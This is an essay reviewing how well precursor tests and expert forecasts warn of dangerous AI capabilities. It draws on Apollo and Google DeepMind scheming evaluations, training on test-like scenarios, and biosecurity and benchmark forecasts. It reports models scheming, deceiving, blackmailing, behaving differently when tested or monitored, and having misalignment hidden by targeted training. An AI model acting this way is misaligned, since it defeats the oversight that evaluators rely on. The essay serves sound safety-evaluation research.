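Apollo did not check whether the precursors predicted scheming better than the general capability index did. If the precursors had no link with scheming apart from general capability, their correlation with the scheming scores would be about 0.816 × 0.412, or 0.34. That is an R² of 11%, compared with 17% for the index. In that case, an evaluator would do better to use the index instead of the precursors.

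### Why the precursors predicted so little

Apollo attributes the difficulty of the hard precursors partly to their design. Without hints, a model often needed one unexpected insight, such as suspecting that something was altering its output. Such interference almost never happens in normal use, so even very capable models didn't check for it and scored zero. They may still have been able to reason about themselves when given cause to.

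The other problem is that scores on the scheming tests depend on both a model's ability to scheme and its inclination to try. Suppose one model could carry out a scheme in 90% of runs but tries in only 10%, while another could do so in 40% and tries in 60%. If ability and inclination are independent, the models score 9% and 24%. The scheming tests would therefore rank the second model higher, even though a perfect test of ability would rank the first higher.

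There is good evidence that a model's inclination to scheme can change separately from its ability to do so. In Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, the released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an early version, although the two probably differed much less in ability. More capable models schemed more overall, but the rates varied widely between tasks.

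*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separated the causes more carefully by varying the instructions in 400 scenarios for five AI agents. Giving an agent an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most. Hints about how to pursue the goal made agents more likely to act on thoughts of scheming. Qwen models schemed at close to the maximum rate after a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed ones. The rates are probably too high, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed. But the differences between settings show how much a scheming score depends on the prompt.

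This may also help explain why Apollo's easy scheming tests were the most predictable. They give the model the most direct guidance on what to consider, so scores may depend less on differences in inclination and more on ability.

### Association without a lead time

Apollo calls its work a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. One strength is that Apollo built the precursors about seven months before it released the direct tests, so it could not have chosen them to fit the later scores. However, it set no thresholds in advance and ran both sets of tests on the same 22 models, so the comparison measures association but does not show how many months of warning the precursors would have given.

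A precursor can correlate weakly with scheming and still be useful as a warning. If every model passed a precursor test a year before any model could scheme, the precursor scores would all be high and would barely correlate with scheming, yet developers would have had a year's notice. Apollo's threshold search is stronger evidence against the precursors, because it found models that schemed despite low precursor scores. To measure lead time, researchers would need to order the models by release date and check whether precursor scores crossed a fixed threshold well before the first model schemed.

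The sample is also small. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from their 18 models and compared two safety tests that were almost uncorrelated across all 18. In a quarter of the groups, the two tests had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Nobody appears to have repeated Apollo's comparison with newer models, but researchers have tested related indicators. Wang and colleagues checked whether models that are good at recognizing unsafe behavior in other agents' records also avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was 0.41 among 18 models and fell to 0.23 among 25. More capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behavior.

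*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar failure, with most of its seven safety benchmarks unable to predict which models would learn harmful behavior during reinforcement learning. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. It predicted harmful behavior only where the model could exploit its training by guessing what the user wanted, which is much the same behavior as sycophancy. An indicator that closely resembles the behavior it predicts may be accurate, but it will miss other ways the same harm can arise.

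### Precursor tests in use at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies on precursors in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues describe five tests of stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and eleven of situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about one's own setup. They argue that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. The safety case holds as long as the model passes fewer than nine awareness tests or fewer than four stealth tests.

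Phuong and colleagues also expect models to pass most of the tests in both sets before becoming capable of scheming. This prediction is much easier to check than most statements in safety frameworks because its thresholds are published, though they admit that the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary. Some of the human scores they used to define a pass on the stealth tests came from only five people.

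Their tests give models clear instructions to act stealthily or break rules, so they measure ability rather than inclination. But they share the weakness of Apollo's hard precursors. Of seven models, the best passed three awareness tests and two stealth tests, and there were four awareness tests that no model ever solved. Models often failed because they did not notice a limitation, and they succeeded far more often when the researchers told them about the relevant settings.

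Phuong and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models lack situational awareness, whereas Apollo treated a similar pattern as a flaw in its tests. Which interpretation is right depends on how people use the model. A low score is reassuring if the model would have to detect everything about its setting without help, but much less so if a user or document might mention the setting, because the model may already be able to act on that information.

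The two organizations' results also conflict on whether models pass the precursor tests before they start scheming. OpenAI's o1 passed only one of the eleven awareness tests and none of the three stealth tests for which Phuong and colleagues report its results. Yet Apollo's December 2024 paper had already listed o1 among five models that "demonstrate in-context scheming capabilities", as quoted in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Phuong and colleagues are concerned with severe harm, which would take much more skill than Apollo's simple scenarios. They also tuned their prompts only for Gemini models, so o1's scores may be too low. Even so, models schemed in simple tests long before they could pass most of the precursor tests, so these tests could not have warned of the first attempts.

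In November 2025, Google DeepMind used the tests to help assess Gemini 3 Pro before its release. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model passed three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, scoring broadly the same as Gemini 2.5 models. Outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind concluded that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

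*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* also found a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3. The flat precursor scores are consistent with this, since a model's inclination to scheme can rise while its ability stays the same. But Google DeepMind used an indirect test to discount a direct finding of deception, so its conclusion depends heavily on whether the precursors are valid.

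*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines that question for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers rated the results as moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities on these particular tests, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in real use. They based these ratings on their own judgment and ran no new tests.

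They also doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders within 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million. The case shows that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a harmful change in time, which weakens the claim that only a very stealthy model could do severe damage. Because it was an accident, it doesn't show that a scheming model could succeed without stealth. If a model can cause severe harm without the precursor ability, a test for that ability can miss the danger.

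In April 2026, Google made stealth and situational awareness a tracked capability level, the category for significant but not severe harm. Five months earlier, Google DeepMind had used nearly the same definition for a critical level. The new framework sets alert thresholds only for critical levels, and its definition of the tracked level does not include how many tests a model must pass, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework alone when the precursors should trigger a warning.

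### When to measure scheming directly

Apollo recommends that evaluators try to build a direct test of scheming before they settle for testing a precursor. A direct test doesn't rely on the assumption that the precursor ability predicts scheming. It can also give some advance warning if it has easy versions, since a model might scheme clumsily in a simple scenario long before it could scheme against real oversight.

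Scheming is unusually hard to measure directly. A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, as Anthropic cautions about its own audits. Monitoring can also have unexpected effects. Ruan and colleagues found that several closed models schemed more in SchemeArena when their actions were monitored but their reasoning was not. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues against reporting a single scheming rate because the automated measures make errors that people find only by reading the transcripts.

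Researchers also disagree about what counts as scheming. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Harry Mayne of Oxford University argues that scheming requires intent, so a model that misbehaves only because of a leading prompt may not qualify. If he is right, Apollo's direct tests are a poor measure of scheming, which partly explains why their results correlated only weakly with those of the precursor tests.

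Precursors are most useful when no model yet has the dangerous capability, or when a model that has it would probably hide it. An ability such as finding a setting in a file is useful in ordinary work, so a model might have less reason to conceal it, but evaluators cannot count on this. Google DeepMind looked for deliberate underperformance by Gemini 3 Pro and found none, though the model sometimes indicated that it knew its environment was artificial. If evaluators cannot measure the dangerous capability, they also cannot check the precursor against it, and must rely on argued assumptions of the kind Barnett and Thiergart describe.

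### What happens when developers train on the indicator

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on scenarios similar to those in three tests where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These tests measure a model's inclination to do such things rather than a precursor ability, but training can undermine either kind of indicator.

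Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases on average. The researchers trained copies of it on different material:

| Additional training | Harmful choices on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
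| A small set of conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, even though the last two rows look equally good. The model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment, although it was trained on only about 1/28 as much text as the model in the row above. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

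Training a model on scenarios similar to those in a test can make the test much less informative. Suppose that an unsafe model takes the harmful option in 22% of scenarios and a safe one in 1%. In 20 independent scenarios, the unsafe model has a 0.7% chance (0.78^20) of a perfect record, meaning it never takes the harmful option, and the safe model has an 82% chance (0.99^20). A perfect record is thus about 118 times as likely from the safe model. If the developer then trains the unsafe model on similar scenarios until its rate is also 1%, both models have an 82% chance of a perfect record. The test can no longer distinguish them, even if the unsafe model still behaves badly everywhere else.

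Something similar seems to have happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on artificial scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with copies of Sonnet 4.

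Opus 4.5 also scored zero on the tests, and its score is more informative than Sonnet 4.5's because Anthropic had not trained Opus 4.5 on similar cases. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic disclosed which models it had trained on such cases.

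## Expert forecasts of when capabilities will arrive

When no suitable test exists, people planning safeguards often ask experts when a capability will arrive. An expert's judgment can serve as an early warning indicator if it includes a probability and a deadline, because someone can later check it. Experts can also forecast harms that no benchmark measures, such as a deadly epidemic.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected and scored many such forecasts. It usually surveys both specialists and superforecasters, who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting contests that were mostly about world politics. In biology, AI mastered a difficult written test much sooner than respondents expected, but helped novices in the laboratory much less than they expected.

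### A test that AI passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. Respondents then gave new estimates under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. Assuming AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate was 1.5%.

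Most respondents thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, within months of the survey, it already did. A company that had scheduled its safeguards for 2030 would have been at least four and a half years late. This forecasting error is unusually clear because respondents had a precise threshold and gave their dates before anyone had compared o3 with the teams.

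### Predicting the laboratory trial

For Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 people predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before they were known. These are the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
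| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, followed by the 30 biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly redrew the samples at random, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time, which suggests this ranking is real but doesn't establish it.

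The virologists' medians imply the smallest ratio between the AI group's success rate and the internet-only group's, and that ratio was the closest to the result. The virologists mainly overestimated how well novices would do, with or without AI. If all 77 respondents had known the true internet-only rate and kept their ratio of 2.25, their forecast for the AI group would have been about 15%. So about 12 points of the respondents' 22-point error came from overestimating novices, and about 10 from overestimating how much AI would help them.

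Even those 10 points are uncertain, because the trial's 95% interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. But the forecast of a 27% success rate was too high, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%.

Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the results and answered again. They now expected 7% of AI users to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is five people instead of four. A repeat of the same size could show that this forecast was much too low, but it could not distinguish a rise to 7% from no improvement.

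### Scoring a probability

A single yes-or-no forecast can be scored with the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and forecasters are compared on their average over many questions. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Their score on that question is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. Specialists said 8.6% and score 0.84. Someone who said 50% would score 0.25.

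Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 20% chance expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16, from reporting 20%, compared with 0.20 from reporting 0% and 0.25 from reporting 50%. To compare a forecaster with a naive rule, researchers can put average Brier scores into the out-of-sample R² formula in place of the squared errors.

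Telling good forecasters from slightly worse ones takes many questions. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22. They would need to answer about 340 independent questions for the gap to be twice its standard error.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad question came from a tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

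| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two naive rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat the rule that continued the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which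 naive rules tend to predict well, so human judgment might do better on other subjects.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes earlier contests that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

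### The expert panel

In 2025 the Institute began surveying a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contains the first results. The Institute has since added forecasts on programming (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*) and on METR's time horizon (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Several of the outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

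| Question | Median expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
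| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years |

Some of these misses are smaller than they look. The programming score came from only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is three problems. A 60% chance by 2040 is also compatible with success in 2026. Short-term forecasts are more informative. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

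The list is also biased towards forecasts that were too low. A score forecast for 2030 can be beaten in 2026, but nobody can show before 2030 that it was too high. Todd, a member of the panel, also chose which questions to discuss.

A survey by the AI Digest avoids the first of these biases, because all its questions had the same deadline, the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyze the answers from the survey's 421 forecasters, most of whom had found it through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

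| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts were much better, so people can predict benchmark scores a year ahead. But on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the crowd added nothing to simple trend extrapolation, which Pimpale and colleagues had used to forecast scores of 87% and 66%, respectively, for almost the same date.

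The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are weak evidence, but the biggest error was again in biology, and forecasters again expected slower progress than occurred.

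### Too slow on tests, too fast in the laboratory

Forecasts of AI's practical effects have sometimes been too low, which contradicts the simple explanation that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by then, and the figure was 5.7%.

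A better dividing line may be between software and physical work. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about clean energy technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Laboratory work resembles carbon removal more than it resembles a benchmark, since equipment, materials and human skill can all limit it. This explanation rests on only a few questions, though.

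Forecasters also misjudge how test scores grow. Todd admits he overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. After a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecast that adds another two points per year will soon be far too low.

In biology, a single mistake could explain both errors. Forecasters may have thought the virology test required the skills of an experienced laboratory scientist. If so, they would have expected AI to need many years to pass it, and expected an AI that passed to be an excellent guide for novices. Both expectations are wrong if the test mostly measures knowledge that a model can learn from text. This is only a conjecture, because different people took part in the two surveys. The Institute could check it by asking one group to forecast both the next models' test scores and the results of the next laboratory trial.

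Forecasters learn from their past errors, so a correction fitted to those errors, such as moving every expert date a few years earlier, may not suit new forecasts. Todd's forecasts improved after 2025, and the AI Digest's forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench score.

### Whether a conditional forecast of risk can be tested

The 1.5% estimate is a conditional forecast of the risk of an epidemic in 2028 if AI matches the virologists. AI has met that condition, so the forecast can be scored at the end of 2028. A year without such an epidemic would provide almost no evidence against the forecast, since it would favor a risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or 1.01. By the surgeons' rule of 3/*n*, it would take about 200 years without an epidemic to rule out an annual risk of 1.5%. An epidemic in 2028 would favor the higher figure by a factor of five, but that evidence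 would come too late to serve as a warning.

A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition never comes true. It also does not imply that the condition causes the outcome. Alexander gives the example of forecasting the economy if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, so a gloomy forecast would not mean that their victory does any harm. Similarly, if AI matches top virologists by early 2026, it is probably improving quickly at other things too, and respondents may have raised their estimates for that reason.

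This matters little for a warning, since an indicator only has to accompany the danger, but it matters much more for choosing safeguards. The experts in the 2025 study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Using those numbers to argue for the safeguards assumes that they would cause the reduction.

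The Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to try to measure how well AI forecasters handle such questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change caused. This could show whether a forecaster can tell causes from correlations, but not whether a particular estimate of epidemic risk is right.

The earlier study's conditional forecast was also a poor guide to what a later panel believed once the condition was true. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 respondents, o3 had already matched the virologists. If the respondents had shared the earlier panel's view, their median estimate for 2028 should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were made up of different people, and some of the later respondents may not have known about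 o3's result or may have taken the test less seriously once a model had passed it.

Defenders of these forecasts do not claim that all of them can be scored. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that claims about what an untried policy would have done "can never be objectively resolved". They mainly want conditional forecasts to identify which near-term events are worth watching. They rate a possible event A by its evidence ratio, which is approximately

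(average risk if A happens − average risk if A does not happen) / typical spread of the forecasts

ignoring the sign of the difference. Suppose that forecasters put the risk of a catastrophe at 8% on average if AI passes a certain test and at 2% if it fails, with a standard deviation of three percentage points in both cases. The ratio is 6/3, or 2. For the result of a baseball game it would be close to zero. A high ratio shows that forecasters agree that an event matters, which can help evaluators decide what to measure, but the forecasters may all be wrong.

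METR (2025) used conditional forecasts, asking experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. When they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecast rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Learning that AI had beaten people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have given them little new information, because many already expected that by 2027. This is a reason to build longer tests, even for someone who distrusts the exact percentages.

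Conditional forecasts can also commit people to a reaction before they see the evidence. Parry and colleagues asked respondents how they would estimate outbreak risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a trial produces that result, anyone can check whether the respondents change their estimates as they said they would. After the real trial found no clear benefit from AI, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

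Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that will take decades to settle. Two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median answer, so their predictions can be scored within days. In earlier experiments, such predictions were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect an error that both teams share. In 2022, a superforecaster would have scored very well by predicting that other superforecasters would give AI almost no chance of an early Olympiad gold.

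In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, which suggests that short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to believe. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 most accurate forecasters of the trial also disagreed widely, and their median of 0.18% was not far from the whole group's 0.3%.
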